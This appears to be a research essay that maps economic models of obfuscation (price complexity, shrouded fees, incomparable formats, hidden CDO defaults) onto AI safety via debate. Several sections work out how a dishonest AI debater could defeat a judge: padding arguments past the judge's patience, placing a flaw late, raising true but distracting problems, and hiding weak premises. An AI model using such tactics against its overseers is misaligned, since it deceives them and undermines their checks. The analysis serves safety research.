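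*Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) models buyers who either learn every price or stay uninformed and pick a seller at random. Their choice depends on how complex prices are across the whole market, so one seller's complicated fees can confuse buyers who never deal with that seller. Sellers mix simple and complex prices, because a low-priced seller wants buyers to compare and a high-priced one does not. As more sellers enter, each is less likely to be the cheapest, and they tend to add complexity.

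The harm depends on how confusion builds up as more sellers use complex prices. *A More General Model of Price Complexity* (Chioveanu, 2019) varies this part of Carlin's model. Suppose there are four sellers, and 80% of buyers are confused when all four use complex prices. If confusion rises in proportion to the number of complex prices, one complex price confuses 20% of buyers. If buyers get better at reading jargon with practice, each further complex price adds less confusion, and the first might confuse 43%. If buyers cope at first but give up as the load grows, the first might confuse only 5%.

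In a large market, almost every seller uses complex prices in all three cases. Profits approach their highest possible level when buyers learn with practice, but approach zero when buyers give up only under a heavy load, because a seller who simplifies then wins back many buyers at once, which keeps sellers competing. The amount of complexity in a market is therefore a poor guide to how badly buyers are doing. Chioveanu also finds that, with two sellers, teaching buyers to understand prices lowers those prices but doesn't lead sellers to make them any clearer.

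### Counting the steps in an argument

Buyers in Ellison and Wolitzky's model always know a price before they pay it, but a judge may accept an argument without ever learning whether it is sound. So a lone proposer with a false claim gains from anything that discourages the judge from checking, whereas a lone seller gains nothing from delay.

Suppose an argument has n steps and the judge accepts it unless a check reveals a flaw. There is a 50% chance that exactly one step is flawed, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Checking a step costs 1, and accepting a flawed argument costs 100. A judge who checks nothing loses 50 on average. A judge who checks every step until the flaw appears makes n checks if the argument is sound and (n + 1)/2 on average if it is not. The expected cost is

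½ × n + ½ × (n + 1)/2 = 0.75n + 0.25.

Checking an argument with 66 steps takes an expected 49.75 units of effort, slightly less than the 50 the judge expects to lose by accepting it unread. With 67 steps, checking takes 50.5, and the judge does better to accept the argument unread. A dishonest proposer that can write 67 steps therefore doesn't need to hide the flaw well. It could also write fewer steps and make each one harder to check. If each check takes 2 units of effort instead of 1, the limit falls from 66 steps to 33.

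A judge can always do at least as well by checking either the whole argument or none of it as by checking only part. Each step found to be sound raises the chance that the next one contains the flaw. In a 66-step argument, that chance rises from 1 in 132 at the first step to 1 in 67 at the last, so a judge who has a reason to start checking has a stronger reason to continue.

Now suppose the judge tires, so that the effort of t checks is t + 0.1t², the same curve as for the tired shopper. The judge will then check every step of a 19-step argument, but only 14 steps if there are 20, four if there are 30 and none if there are 46 or more. A proposer can use the shop's tactic by opening with steps that are sound but slow to check, and leaving the flaw until the judge is tired. Checking the steps in random order would counter the placement of the flaw, but not the length of the argument. A judge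 who is new to a field is also open to something like signal jamming, because a laborious opening suggests that the rest will be just as hard.

The critic can change these calculations. If it can point to the flawed step, the judge makes one check and the length of the argument no longer matters. If it can only narrow the flaw down to a group of steps, the size of that group replaces n. The ten-round argument in Barnes and Christiano's logic example had 1,024 leaves, and a judge working through them would make about 768 checks on average. A critic that chose the right half four times in a row would narrow these to 64, just few enough to be worth checking. But the critic in that example has to guess at each split, so the 64 leaves it chose would contain the flaw only one time in 16.

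Length helps the proposer only because this judge accepts whatever goes unchecked.

### Stalling until the judge gives up

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models a debate whose judge has limited patience. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for a number that depends on some of them. Two debaters who know everything each give an answer, then take turns revealing one feature at a time. They choose which features to reveal but cannot lie about the values. After N turns each, the judge estimates the answer from the revealed features and favours the debater whose answer is closer to that estimate.

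If the answer depends on at most N features, debate works, because an honest debater can reveal them all without help. With N + 1 features, it can fail. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of N + 1 switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. Neither debater can reveal all the switches alone, and the judge's estimate stays at one half until every switch is known. Debaters who want to match that estimate will both answer one half, although the true answer is 0 or 1.

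Kovařík and Carey then show how a dishonest debater can use up the judge's patience with true statements. They add two unlikely features to the question, a problem that would make the answer 0 and a fix that cancels it. Each is so unlikely that the judge ignores it until someone mentions it. Both are present in the world they consider, so the true answer does not change. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing the fix.

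The question can contain many such pairs, and a single problem may take several facts to explain away. Suppose each side has 15 turns and the honest debater needs 10 of them to make the case. If the dishonest debater uses two turns to raise two problems that take three facts each to answer, the honest debater needs six more turns, for a total of 16, and runs out.

A fixed limit on patience is an extreme version of the convex cost in Ellison and Wolitzky's model, since spending time is no burden up to the limit and impossible beyond it. The judge in this debate is also more naive than their buyers. It updates its beliefs correctly on each fact but treats the facts as if they came up by chance, ignoring why a debater chose to mention them. Grossman's buyer would ask why, but the answer would still be unclear, because a debater who has run out of time looks the same as one who has no fix to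 offer.

Kovařík and Carey suggest testing whether a debate has gone wrong by reversing the order in which the debaters speak. In their model, speaking second never hurts a debater. If reversing the order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so developers could run it on real debates. A small difference is less informative, since both orders can lead to the same wrong answer.

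In the stalling example, the honest debater knows every fix and lacks only the turns to reveal them, so extra turns would be enough if the other side had no further problems to raise. Extra turns help much less against an obfuscated argument, because the honest debater does not know which step to attack.

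## Models in which buyers misjudge fees and formats

The shoppers in the search models may stop looking too soon, but they know the price before they pay. Many real buyers don't know the full cost. Over a printer's life, its ink can cost ten times as much as the printer, and in one survey only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. Economists have modelled buyers who overlook a fee, judge a long contract by a single part, or fail to compare two prices because the sellers state them differently. A judge in an AI debate could make similar mistakes with an argument.

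### Fees that buyers overlook

A shrouded attribute is a fee or feature that some buyers overlook when they choose, because the seller hides it. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why a rival may gain nothing by telling those buyers about it, even if advertising is free.

Their example is a hotel room that costs the hotel $100 to supply. Guests also spend $20 on extras such as parking, phone calls and room service, which cost the hotel nothing, but they don't think about these when they book. Competition therefore pushes the advertised room price down to $80, where the hotel breaks even. A rival called Transparent then charges $100 for a room with free extras and advertises to warn travellers about the first hotel's fees. A traveller who takes in the warning can avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone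 or taking a taxi, an inconvenience worth $10. Including that inconvenience, the first hotel now costs this traveller $90, which is still less than the $100 at Transparent. The first hotel loses its income from extras, but Transparent gains no guests from its advertisements.

A buyer who learns about a hidden fee becomes less profitable for every seller, so no seller has a reason to teach buyers about it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing.

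The same thing can happen when some buyers are aware of the fee from the start. Suppose 80% of guests are myopic, meaning they ignore the extras when they book. The other 20% are sophisticated. They assume that a hotel that doesn't mention its fees charges the highest fee it can, much as Grossman's buyer assumes that an unlabelled box is empty, and they avoid the extras. The average guest now spends $16 on extras, so the competitive room price is $84. Myopic guests pay $104 in total, while sophisticated guests pay $84 and put up with $10 of inconvenience. The hotel makes $4 on each myopic guest and loses $16 on each sophisticated one. It cannot raise the room price to drive the sophisticated guests away, because the myopic guests would leave too.

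The result requires enough myopic guests to subsidise the others. If only 40% were myopic, the room would cost $92, and a sophisticated guest would face a total of $102. Transparent could then win these guests at $100. In general, sellers keep the fee hidden when the share of myopic buyers is greater than the cost of avoiding the fee divided by the highest fee a seller can charge. In the hotel example, this threshold is 10/20, or one half. If the share is lower, hotels advertise a $90 room with $10 extras, and no guest avoids the extras.

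When a product has several hidden fees, Gabaix and Laibson apply this condition to each one. A large fee that is easy to avoid is therefore more likely to stay hidden than a small one that is hard to avoid, even though a warning about the large fee would help buyers more.

Gabaix and Laibson do not discuss debate, but one can extend their model to it by treating the proposer as the seller and the judge as a myopic buyer who overlooks a premise. One inference is that the visible part of a dishonest argument may look better than an honest argument, just as the $84 room looks like a better deal than the $100 room because part of its price is not included in the $84. A dishonest proposer can move the weakness of its case into a premise that the judge won't examine, while an honest proposer leaves the difficulties in view. A judge who compares only the visible steps would then tend to prefer the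 dishonest argument.

The critic is in a better position than Transparent because a critic who exposes a bad premise wins if the judge drops the proposer's answer, whereas Transparent gains nothing from guests who learn about the fees and stay where they are. But this advantage may disappear when both debaters depend on the same premise. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, a buyer who learns about the fee from one seller becomes wary of all sellers, and a judge might likewise apply a warning to both arguments. Suppose the judge scores the proposer's argument at 80 and the critic's at 70, and 30 points of each come from an unreliable survey. If the critic exposes the survey, the scores fall to 50 and 40, and the critic still loses.

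Debate would therefore be weakest at exposing assumptions that help both sides. This problem may be common in self-play, since two copies of the same model are likely to rely on the same convenient assumptions.

### Contracts judged by one part

Some buyers look at the details but can check only a few. A bank may charge for hundreds of services, and a new customer doesn't know which ones they will need. Spiegler (2005), in *Competition over Agents with Boundedly Rational Expectations*, considers a customer who picks one service at random, compares banks' fees for it, and chooses the bank with the best terms. The customer is then subject to all of that bank's fees.

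In the model, a contract has a very large number of parts that each create the same amount of value, and the seller decides how much of each part's value goes to the buyer. Spiegler shows why a seller would rather vary its terms across parts than offer the same terms throughout. Suppose a seller has two rivals, and the buyer's share of any part of a rival's contract is equally likely to be anything from nothing to everything. If the seller gives the buyer half the value of every part, it beats both rivals on a randomly chosen part only a quarter of the time. If it instead gives away everything on half of the parts and nothing on the others, it wins the half of buyers who happen to check a generous part. The contract is worth the same to buyers on average, but the seller attracts twice as many of them and doubles its profit.

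When all the sellers reason this way, there is only one equilibrium in which they behave alike. The terms become more extreme as the number of sellers grows, but the contract is always worth the same to the buyer on average:

| Sellers | Parts where the buyer gets everything | Buyer's share of the other parts | Buyer's average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 0% to 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 38% | 0% to 57% | 50% |
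| 6 | 49% | 0% to 10% | 50% |
| Very many | 50% | Close to 0% | 50% |

The average stays at 50% because each seller faces a trade-off. Suppose a seller gives away everything on a fraction *a* of the parts and keeps everything on the rest. It attracts only buyers who checked a generous part, so its number of customers is proportional to *a*. It keeps a fraction 1 − *a* of the value from each customer. Its profit is therefore proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is highest when *a* is one half. Additional rivals take some of its customers, but in the same proportion whatever *a* is, so one half is still best.

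In Spiegler's model, more sellers lead to more obfuscation and no better terms. Shops often sell a few goods below cost to attract customers. Spiegler suggests that this can be a way to confuse buyers, who learn little from the low prices about the rest of the shop, though it may look like fierce competition. In a version where sellers also choose quality, they spend too much on the parts of their offer meant to attract buyers. Once there are enough sellers, each new one adds to the waste, and buyers bear the whole cost.

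Having a good alternative does not protect these buyers. Suppose they can stay out of the market and keep something they know is worth 70% of the value at stake. The sellers respond by offering full value on half the parts and nothing on the rest. With five sellers, about 97% of buyers find at least one full-value offer on the part they check and give up the alternative. They get contracts worth 50% on average, so they would have been better off staying out.

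Competition still works on any part of an offer that all buyers check. If everyone looks at the main interest rate on an account, banks will compete away their profit on it, while charging as much as they can for services whose fees nobody checks.

Spiegler's buyer resembles a judge who samples one step of an argument, and the seller resembles the debater who proposes the argument. But the seller makes money on each overpriced part and so wants many of them, while the debater gains only by winning. One false step may be enough to reach a false conclusion, so the debater should make all the other steps correct.

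Checking more parts should help a judge less than it helps a buyer. Spiegler considers buyers who sample K parts of each contract and compare the averages. If the buyers also have a perfect alternative, a seller attracts only those whose whole sample is perfect, and it does best by making one part in every K + 1 bad. If buyers sample nine parts, the seller makes 10% of its parts bad, and only 39% of samples are perfect. If a debater puts one false step in an argument of 100 steps, a judge who samples nine steps will miss it 91% of the time. Missing it also matters more, because one false step may leave the argument proving nothing, while a contract with one bad part in 100 is still a good contract.

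The outcome also depends on who picks the part to check. Spiegler notes that sellers could charge close to the monopoly price if they could direct buyers to a particular part, for example through advertising. If buyers knew which service they would need and checked that one, ordinary price competition would follow. By analogy, a debate judge who lets the proposer pick the step to check should almost always see a sound one. A critic can pick a better step only if it knows where the flaw is, so with an obfuscated argument the judge might as well pick one at random.

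The model also suggests a risk in letting a judge choose among many arguments. Suppose a judge has a cautious default answer but abandons it whenever the step the judge checks in an argument looks perfect. Each additional argument gives the judge another chance to replace a good default with a bad answer. This risk is smaller in a debate between two systems than in a contest where many systems submit arguments and the judge approves the most impressive one.

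### Prices stated in different formats

A price format is the way a seller states a price, and it affects whether buyers can compare two offers. For example, one shop may price cheese by the pound and another by the kilogram, or two phone companies may group foreign countries differently when they list call charges. *Price Competition under Limited Comparability* (Piccione and Spiegler, 2011) studies sellers who choose both a price and a format.

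In their model, two sellers offer the same item, which costs them nothing to supply and is worth, say, $100 to the buyer. The buyer starts with one of the sellers at random, like a bank customer who already has an account, and switches only if the formats allow a comparison and the other offer is cheaper.

Suppose two sellers can state prices only in dollars or pounds, and buyers don't know the exchange rate. If one seller chooses its currency by tossing a coin, the buyer has a 50% chance of being able to compare the offers, whichever currency the other seller uses. In equilibrium, both sellers choose each currency half the time and vary their prices between $33.33 and $100. These are the same prices as in Anderson and Renault's market, where half the buyers were informed, but here the sellers' formats determine how many buyers can compare.

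Piccione and Spiegler find that competition drives prices down to cost only if there is some format that buyers can compare with every other format. A seller with a low price would then use that format to make sure that buyers noticed, and its rival could not prevent the comparison by choosing a different format.

When no such format exists, sellers always make some profit. A weaker condition, called weighted regularity, determines whether they make more than the minimum that the buyers' confusion allows. It holds if a seller can choose among the formats at random so that the chance of a comparison is the same whatever format its rival uses, for example by tossing a coin between dollars and pounds.

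Piccione and Spiegler explain weighted regularity through a game of hide-and-seek. A seller with a high price wants to avoid comparison, so it acts as the hider, and a seller with a low price acts as the seeker. Under weighted regularity, the same mixture of formats suits both, and a seller's average profit is as low as it can be. Without it, the best formats for hiding differ from the best formats for seeking. Expensive sellers then use formats that are hard to compare, cheap sellers use easy ones, and profits are higher than the minimum.

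In this second kind of market, helping buyers compare some of the formats can raise prices. Suppose there are two simple formats and four complex ones. Buyers can always compare two prices in the same format. When the formats differ, they have a 50% chance of being able to compare the prices if at least one format is simple, and no chance if both are complex. The first row of the table shows the results from Piccione and Spiegler's formulas, and the other rows show two separate changes that a regulator might make.

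| | Sellers using a simple format | Chance that the buyer can compare | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 50% | $62.50 |
| Merge the two simple formats into one | 33% | 44% | $66.67 |
| Raise the chance of comparing simple with complex formats to 60% | 70% | 64% | $50.50 |

A rule that standardises only the formats that are already simple can make the market less competitive. Merging these formats would help buyers if sellers didn't react. But because buyers can then always compare two simple prices, a seller charging a middling price in the simple format is more likely to lose buyers to a cheaper rival, and some of these sellers switch to a complex format. This helps the most expensive sellers, who also use complex formats, because buyers find it harder to compare two complex prices than a complex price with a simple one. A seller charging $100 now faces a comparison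 33% of the time instead of 37.5%.

Chioveanu and Zhou (2013), in *Price Competition with Consumer Confusion*, study a similar market in which sellers can confuse buyers by using price formats that are complicated or differ from their rivals'. When there are more sellers, they rely more on complicated formats, which can raise total profits and leave buyers worse off.

In a debate, the corresponding buyer is a judge who cannot compare two arguments built on different concepts. Barnes's debate about the two pipes was close to this, since a judge had no common terms for comparing the Bernoulli argument with the perpetual motion argument. The proposer and critic would both be sellers, and defending a false answer would correspond to charging a high price. A judge who cannot compare the arguments would keep whichever answer they started with.

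The hide-and-seek game fits debate better than it fits the market, because debate is also zero-sum. The dishonest debater hides and the honest one seeks. Suppose the judge starts with one of the two answers at random and picks the true one whenever a comparison is possible. If the chance of a comparison is 50%, the judge will be right 75% of the time. If both debaters choose at random among ten sets of concepts that the judge cannot translate into one another, the judge will be right only 55% of the time. These figures are inferences from the model and depend on its simple assumptions.

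Real debaters take turns, which should help the honest side. An honest debater who speaks second can answer in the opponent's terms instead of guessing them in advance. But using the same terms helps little if the honest debater can't find the mistake, as Barnes couldn't in the pipe debate.

The warning about partial standardisation applies to AI debate only in some cases. If one debater has to defend a false answer, it will use the complex formats whether or not the simple ones are merged. In the example with six formats, the judge would be right 75% of the time before and after the merger. Better translation between simple and complex arguments would help. If it raised the chance that the judge can compare them from 50% to 60%, the judge's accuracy would rise to 80%.

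Merging the simple formats could do harm if each debater also chose how far to stretch the truth, as a seller chooses how much to charge. A debater who exaggerated only moderately might move from a clear argument to an obscure one, because a more honest opponent could too easily expose the exaggeration in a clear one. Developers who want to make arguments easier to compare might therefore do better to start with the obscure ones.

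Piccione and Spiegler also assume that a seller can state any price in any format, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. It seems even less likely to hold for arguments. A debater can defend a false total in vague prose but will struggle to do so in a short calculation that the judge can check. Rules about the form of an argument can therefore make two arguments easier to compare and also limit which false claims a debater can make.

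## Models in which a complex message can be honest

A judge who rejects every argument that is too long to check will also reject many true ones. A milder rule would be to trust complex arguments a little less. Whether that is fair depends on why honest parties send complex messages. They may have something complicated to explain, or their own reasons to avoid close inspection. Economists have modelled both cases, and in many of their models, complexity is weak evidence of whether the sender is honest.

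### Managers who write for experts and amateurs

Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, model a company manager who has private news and must report on it to investors. Some investors are experts who can follow a complex report, while the rest understand only simple ones. The manager wants the highest possible share price, which is the average of what all investors think the company is worth. There are three kinds of report:

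- A simple report is readable for everyone but leaves out detail, so it may fail to convey the news.
- An informative complex report gives experts the full news and tells the others nothing.
- An obfuscated report is just as hard to read, but much of it is padding. Experts often learn little from it, although they recognise the padding.

Amateurs can see that a report is complex but cannot tell which kind of complex report it is.

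In one of their illustrations, Aghamolla and Smith assume that half of investors are experts, and that simple and obfuscated reports each convey the news 30% of the time to investors who can read them. On average, an informative complex report then reaches 50% of investors, a simple one 30% and an obfuscated one 15%. If the company is worth $20 more than investors expected, the three reports raise the price by $10, $6 and $3, before investors draw any conclusions from the manager's choice of report. If it is worth $20 less, the price falls by the same amounts. A manager with very good news therefore prefers the informative complex report, and one with very bad news prefers to obfuscate.

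Some managers with moderately bad news write simple reports because a complex report would lower the price more. They don't obfuscate, because experts would recognise the padding and assume that the news was very bad. Some managers in the model cannot choose how complex their report is, for example because regulation dictates its form. If every manager with a choice wrote a complex report, investors would assume that a simple one came from a manager without a choice and would not change their estimate of the company's value. Suppose the company is equally likely to be worth anything from $50 to $150, and half of the managers have no choice. The manager who is undecided between the two kinds of complex report then has a company worth about $15 less than average. Either complex report would lower the price by about $7.50, but a simple one would lower it by only $4.50.

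Solving Aghamolla and Smith's equilibrium conditions for this example gives the following choices:

| What the company is worth | Report | Share of managers who have a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $81 | Obfuscated | 31% |
| $81 to $88 | Simple | 7% |
| More than $88 | Informative complex | 62% |

A company with a simple report is worth $97 on average, and one with a complex report is worth about $101, so an investor who marked down every complex report would be making a mistake.

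The model always has an equilibrium of this kind if an informative complex report reaches more investors than a simple one. If it reaches only slightly more, there is also a second equilibrium, in which simple reports carry good news on average and complexity is a bad sign. If a simple report reaches more investors than a complex one, managers with good news always write simply and those with very bad news obfuscate. So complexity is a reliable bad sign when little would be lost by simplifying. Aghamolla and Smith suggest that the model also applies to researchers presenting results to an audience in which only some people follow the methods. A debater before a lay judge is in a similar position.

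### What company reports show

Aghamolla and Smith used 203,749 quarterly company reports from 1994 to 2019 to test the prediction that both very good and very bad news lead to complex reports. They measured complexity in several ways, including the Fog index, which rises with longer sentences and longer words. They measured the news by the unusual change in the share price over the three days around the earnings announcement. Reports were most complex after large moves in either direction.

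The pattern is statistically strong, but the differences are very small. Aghamolla and Smith estimate that a report's Fog index is about 0.09 points higher when the share price rises 20% than when it doesn't change, and about 0.12 points higher when it falls 20%. A typical report scores about 19.5, so no reader could notice such a difference in a single report.

Companies with dramatic results may simply have more to explain. To allow for this, Aghamolla and Smith controlled for the complexity of analysts' questions on company calls, since analysts have little reason to obfuscate. The pattern remained, and it was stronger in companies with more institutional shareholders, who are probably more expert. These results fit the model, but they don't show that the complex reports with good news were more informative, and Aghamolla and Smith call the test exploratory.

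Bertomeu (2023), in *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity*, praises the theory but disputes one of its implications. It predicts that, in the equilibrium that always exists, share prices rise on average after complex reports, which he says is contrary to the evidence. He proposes a simplified version in which simple reports indicate good news and investors are more sceptical of complexity. If he is right, complexity is a mildly bad sign in company reports, even though some managers with excellent news also write complex ones.

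### Discouraging a reader who already agrees

An honest party may also add complexity that informs nobody. In Perez-Richet and Prady's *Complicating to Persuade?* (2012), a sender, such as a bank seeking a credit rating, wants approval for a product. The sender knows whether the product is good or bad and chooses how complex to make the report. The reader sees how complex the report is, decides how much effort to spend understanding it, forms an imperfect impression, and then approves or rejects the product.

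Perez-Richet and Prady assume that a bad sender can always copy a good one. Both therefore choose the same complexity, because a bad sender who chose differently would reveal itself. In this model, complexity is not evidence of quality. The two senders could share many different levels of complexity, and Perez-Richet and Prady select the one that the good sender likes best, since the bad one has to follow.

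What the good sender likes depends on what the reader already believes. Suppose the reader's impression is a score that varies around one average for good products and a lower average for bad ones. The better the reader understands the report, the further apart these averages are. Suppose also that the reader starts out 80% sure that the product is good and considers both kinds of mistake equally costly. The approval rates follow from one of Perez-Richet and Prady's examples:

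| Distance between the averages, in standard deviations | Good products approved | Bad products approved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 5% |
| 1.7 | 95% | 50% |
| 1 | 97% | 81% |
| 0.5 | More than 99% | 99% |

When the reader's initial belief favors approval, the good sender does best if the reader understands either almost everything or almost nothing. If the subject is so hard that no report could get the distance above 1.7, and adding complexity takes little effort, the good sender gains from adding it, because a reader who learns little falls back on the initial belief and approves. If the reader starts out only 20% sure, the good sender gains from simplifying, because its chance of approval is 95% at a distance of 4 but only 19% at a distance of 1. More complexity always leaves the reader worse off, but it is not evidence against the sender.

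Perez-Richet and Prady also consider a reader who can't tell how complex the report is. The bad sender then no longer needs to match the good one's complexity. When the reader leans towards approval and the subject is hard enough, the good sender writes more simply than comes naturally, and the bad sender less simply. So if a judge starts to penalise a visible measure such as length, dishonest debaters may quickly learn to match the honest ones on it.

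In *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023), a seller chooses whether to make a good or a bad product and how complex to make it. The seller earns more from selling a bad product than a good one. The buyer sees how hard the product is to understand but doesn't know how much of the difficulty the seller caused. The buyer then gets a signal about the product's quality, which is less reliable when the product is harder to understand.

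A simplified version shows the incentives. Suppose the signal is wrong 20% of the time for a simple product and 40% of the time for a complex one. The buyer accepts if they are at least 50% sure that the product is good. For now, assume the buyer doesn't treat complexity itself as evidence about quality.

| Buyer's initial belief that the product is good | Good product accepted if simple | Good product accepted if complex | Bad product accepted if simple | Bad product accepted if complex |
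|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 70% | 80% | 100% | 20% | 100% |

At 30%, a signal about a complex product is too unreliable to change the buyer's mind, so even a seller with a bad product simplifies it and hopes for a mistakenly good signal. At 70%, the buyer would accept a complex product whatever the signal, so even a seller with a good product adds complexity to avoid a mistakenly bad signal. Complexity indicates a bad product only in the middle range, where sellers with good products simplify and those with bad products complicate. Asriyan and colleagues find the same pattern when buyers also draw conclusions from the complexity itself, with some mixed behaviour between the three ranges.

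Malenko (2020) reaches a similar result in a simpler model where the seller doesn't know whether its product is good. If the product is very likely to be good, the seller chooses as much complexity as possible.

Asriyan and colleagues show that the pattern depends on the signal being imperfect. If simplifying a product could make its quality perfectly clear, every seller would make good, simple products, and buyers could safely reject anything complex. This is close to Grossman's market, where a label makes quality clear. They also find that complexity and quality rise together when sellers' and buyers' interests become more aligned, while complexity rises and quality falls when buyers want the product more. More competition leads to simpler and better products. This differs from Ellison and Wolitzky's model because in Asriyan and colleagues' model a seller's complexity affects only what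 buyers learn about that seller's product.

This suggests that a debate judge has most reason to suspect complexity when they have no favourite answer. A complex argument for the answer the judge already prefers may come from an honest debater who doesn't want to risk a misunderstanding. An honest debater with a surprising answer needs the judge to understand it, so any complexity left in their argument probably comes from the subject.

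### How far complexity should lower belief

The honest arguments in the 2020 physics debates were also long, so how strongly a judge should treat complexity as a sign of dishonesty depends on how much more often dishonest arguments are complex. Suppose 60% of dishonest arguments and 40% of honest ones are complex. By Bayes' rule, a complex argument multiplies the judge's odds that the argument is honest by 40/60, or two-thirds, and a simple one multiplies them by 60/40, or 1.5.

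| Belief that the argument is honest | After seeing that it is complex | After seeing that it is simple |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 80% | 73% | 86% |

If accepting a false answer is as bad as rejecting a true one, this evidence can change the verdict only when the judge initially thinks the answer has a 40% to 60% chance of being true. A judge who starts at 80% and still rejects every complex argument will be right only 60% of the time, compared with 80% for a judge who accepts everything. If accepting a false answer is three times as bad as rejecting a true one, the range becomes 67% to 82%.

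If a debate has one honest and one dishonest argument, and the complexity of one doesn't depend on the other, the two will differ in complexity 52% of the time. In those cases, the simpler argument is the honest one 69% of the time. A judge who picks the simpler argument, and guesses when they are equally complex, will be right 60% of the time.

These averages may hide large differences between questions. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the judge starts at 50%:

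| Questions | Honest arguments that are complex | Dishonest arguments that are complex | Belief after a complex argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| Hard | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| All | 40% | 60% | 40% |

A judge who applies the average penalty to every question is too trusting on the easy ones and too suspicious on the hard ones. Rejecting every complex argument on the hard questions would throw out 70% of the true answers. To avoid these errors, the judge needs to know which questions are hard, and an outsider to the field often doesn't. The judge could adapt Aghamolla and Smith's control by checking how complicated the subject seems when people with nothing to gain discuss it, for example in textbook answers to similar questions.

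Judges may also apply too small a penalty. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (*Complex Disclosure*, 2018), senders profited from complex reports because readers made systematic mistakes.

Even if dishonest debaters adapt until complexity is no longer evidence of dishonesty, a penalty could still help by changing the arguments they write. Aghamolla and Smith find that investors would learn more if managers could not choose to obfuscate, partly because managers with good news would worry less about being mistaken for obfuscators. In the example with companies worth $50 to $150, suppose that 30% of the reports from managers without a choice are simple, 40% are obfuscated and 30% are complex but informative. On average, about 34% of investors then learn the news. That share would rise to 39% if managers with a choice could not obfuscate, and fall to 30% if every report had to be simple.

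A length limit, such as the 100-word turns in Carro and colleagues' debates, is closer to the rule that every report must be simple, because it removes useful detail along with the padding. That rule would help if simple reports got the news across 60% of the time instead of 30%, since they would then reach more investors than even the most informative complex report. A blanket penalty in debate likewise makes sense when the true answer has a short argument that the judge can follow. On questions like those in the physics debates, it would mostly punish honest debaters whose answers take many steps to explain.

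## Flaws that are computationally hard to find

In the previous models, a patient enough buyer could visit every shop or read every fee and uncover everything the sellers hide. Other flaws stay hidden even from a buyer who has all the documents, because finding them would take more computation than any real computer can do. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) shows how a bank could hide bad loans in this way. Its model is the closest one in economics to an obfuscated argument.

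### Bad loans in plain sight

Arora and colleagues study collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), financial products that pool many loans. The bank that sells a CDO usually knows more about the loans than the buyer does. Economists have seen pooling as a remedy for this, because a few bad loans hardly matter in a large pool with a margin of safety.

A small version of their model shows how a bank can use the remedy against buyers. Suppose a bank has 1,000 classes of loans, each with 100 loans to similar borrowers. In 50 bad classes every loan defaults, and in the rest each loan has a 50% chance of default. The bank knows which classes are bad, but buyers know only roughly how many there are. The bank creates 1,000 products, each containing one loan from each of 100 different classes. A product pays the value of 35 repaid loans if at most 65 of its loans default, and nothing otherwise.

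| How the bank sells the loans | Products that fail | Repayments that buyers lose |
|---|---|---|
| One by one | None | 2,500 |
| In random pools | About 4 | About 150 |
| With 40 bad loans in each of 125 products | About 110 | About 3,850 |

Random pooling removes most of the harm from the bad loans, but deliberately pooling them together does more harm than selling them one by one. The bank needs surprisingly few bad loans to do this. Defaults among 100 good loans typically vary by only about five either way, well within the safety margin of 15, but replacing 40 of those loans with bad ones raises the average number of defaults from 50 to 70. In a pool of 10,000 loans, a few hundred bad ones would be enough.

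Arora and colleagues call the 125 products a booby trap. They assume that every buyer can see which loans are in which products. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every set of 50 classes for one that turned up too often in the same products. Such a cluster almost never arises by chance, so finding one would expose the bank, but there are about 10⁸⁵ sets to check.

In a market this small, the buyer could look for bad classes by counting how many products each pair of classes shares. Two ordinary classes share about 10 products, while two bad classes share about 80. The bank needs a larger market and a thinner cluster to defeat shortcuts like this. The buyer then faces the planted dense subgraph problem, which is to tell a random network from one where somebody has added a patch with too many links. Here the links connect classes to products.

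Nobody has proved that this problem is hard. Arora and colleagues assume that no fast algorithm can solve it for clusters of the relevant size, which is consistent with the best algorithms they know of. Cryptographers have proposed a code based on a similar assumption. In a shorter 2011 version with the same title, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is more specialised than P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. P ≠ NP also implies only that some networks are hard to analyse, whereas the bank needs typical ones to be hard. A better algorithm would reduce how much loss a bank could hide.

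### What an honest bank loses

A car dealer can reassure buyers with a warranty, but a bank that has not set a trap has no simple way to prove it. Computer scientists believe that there is no short proof that a network contains no dense cluster. Buyers who can't rule out a trap therefore do best to assume there is one.

Arora and colleagues work out what this costs a bank with an average share of bad classes. Suppose the bank would accept 90 cents in cash for loans worth $1. It knows that 10% of its classes are bad, but buyers think the share could be anything up to 20%. The bank loses value because buyers pay less, or because it keeps some loans to signal that they are good. In their illustration, the loss as a share of the value of a portfolio with no bad classes is:

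- 6.2% if the bank doesn't pool the loans
- 2.3% if it sells many pools to buyers who can rule out a trap
- 8.5% if it sells many pools to buyers who cannot
- 9% if it sells nothing.

Once buyers know that they can't detect a trap, pooling thus makes the honest bank worse off than selling the loans directly. The same problem arises when a judge distrusts every long argument, but no amount of reading would help these buyers.

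In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove tampering even after the loans have defaulted. That makes the theory hard to test, and Arora and colleagues offer no evidence that any bank has tampered in this way. They mention the 2010 allegation that Goldman Sachs let an investor help choose the mortgages for Abacus, a CDO the investor was betting against. But the buyers did not know how Goldman Sachs had selected the mortgages, so this would be an ordinary case of withheld information.

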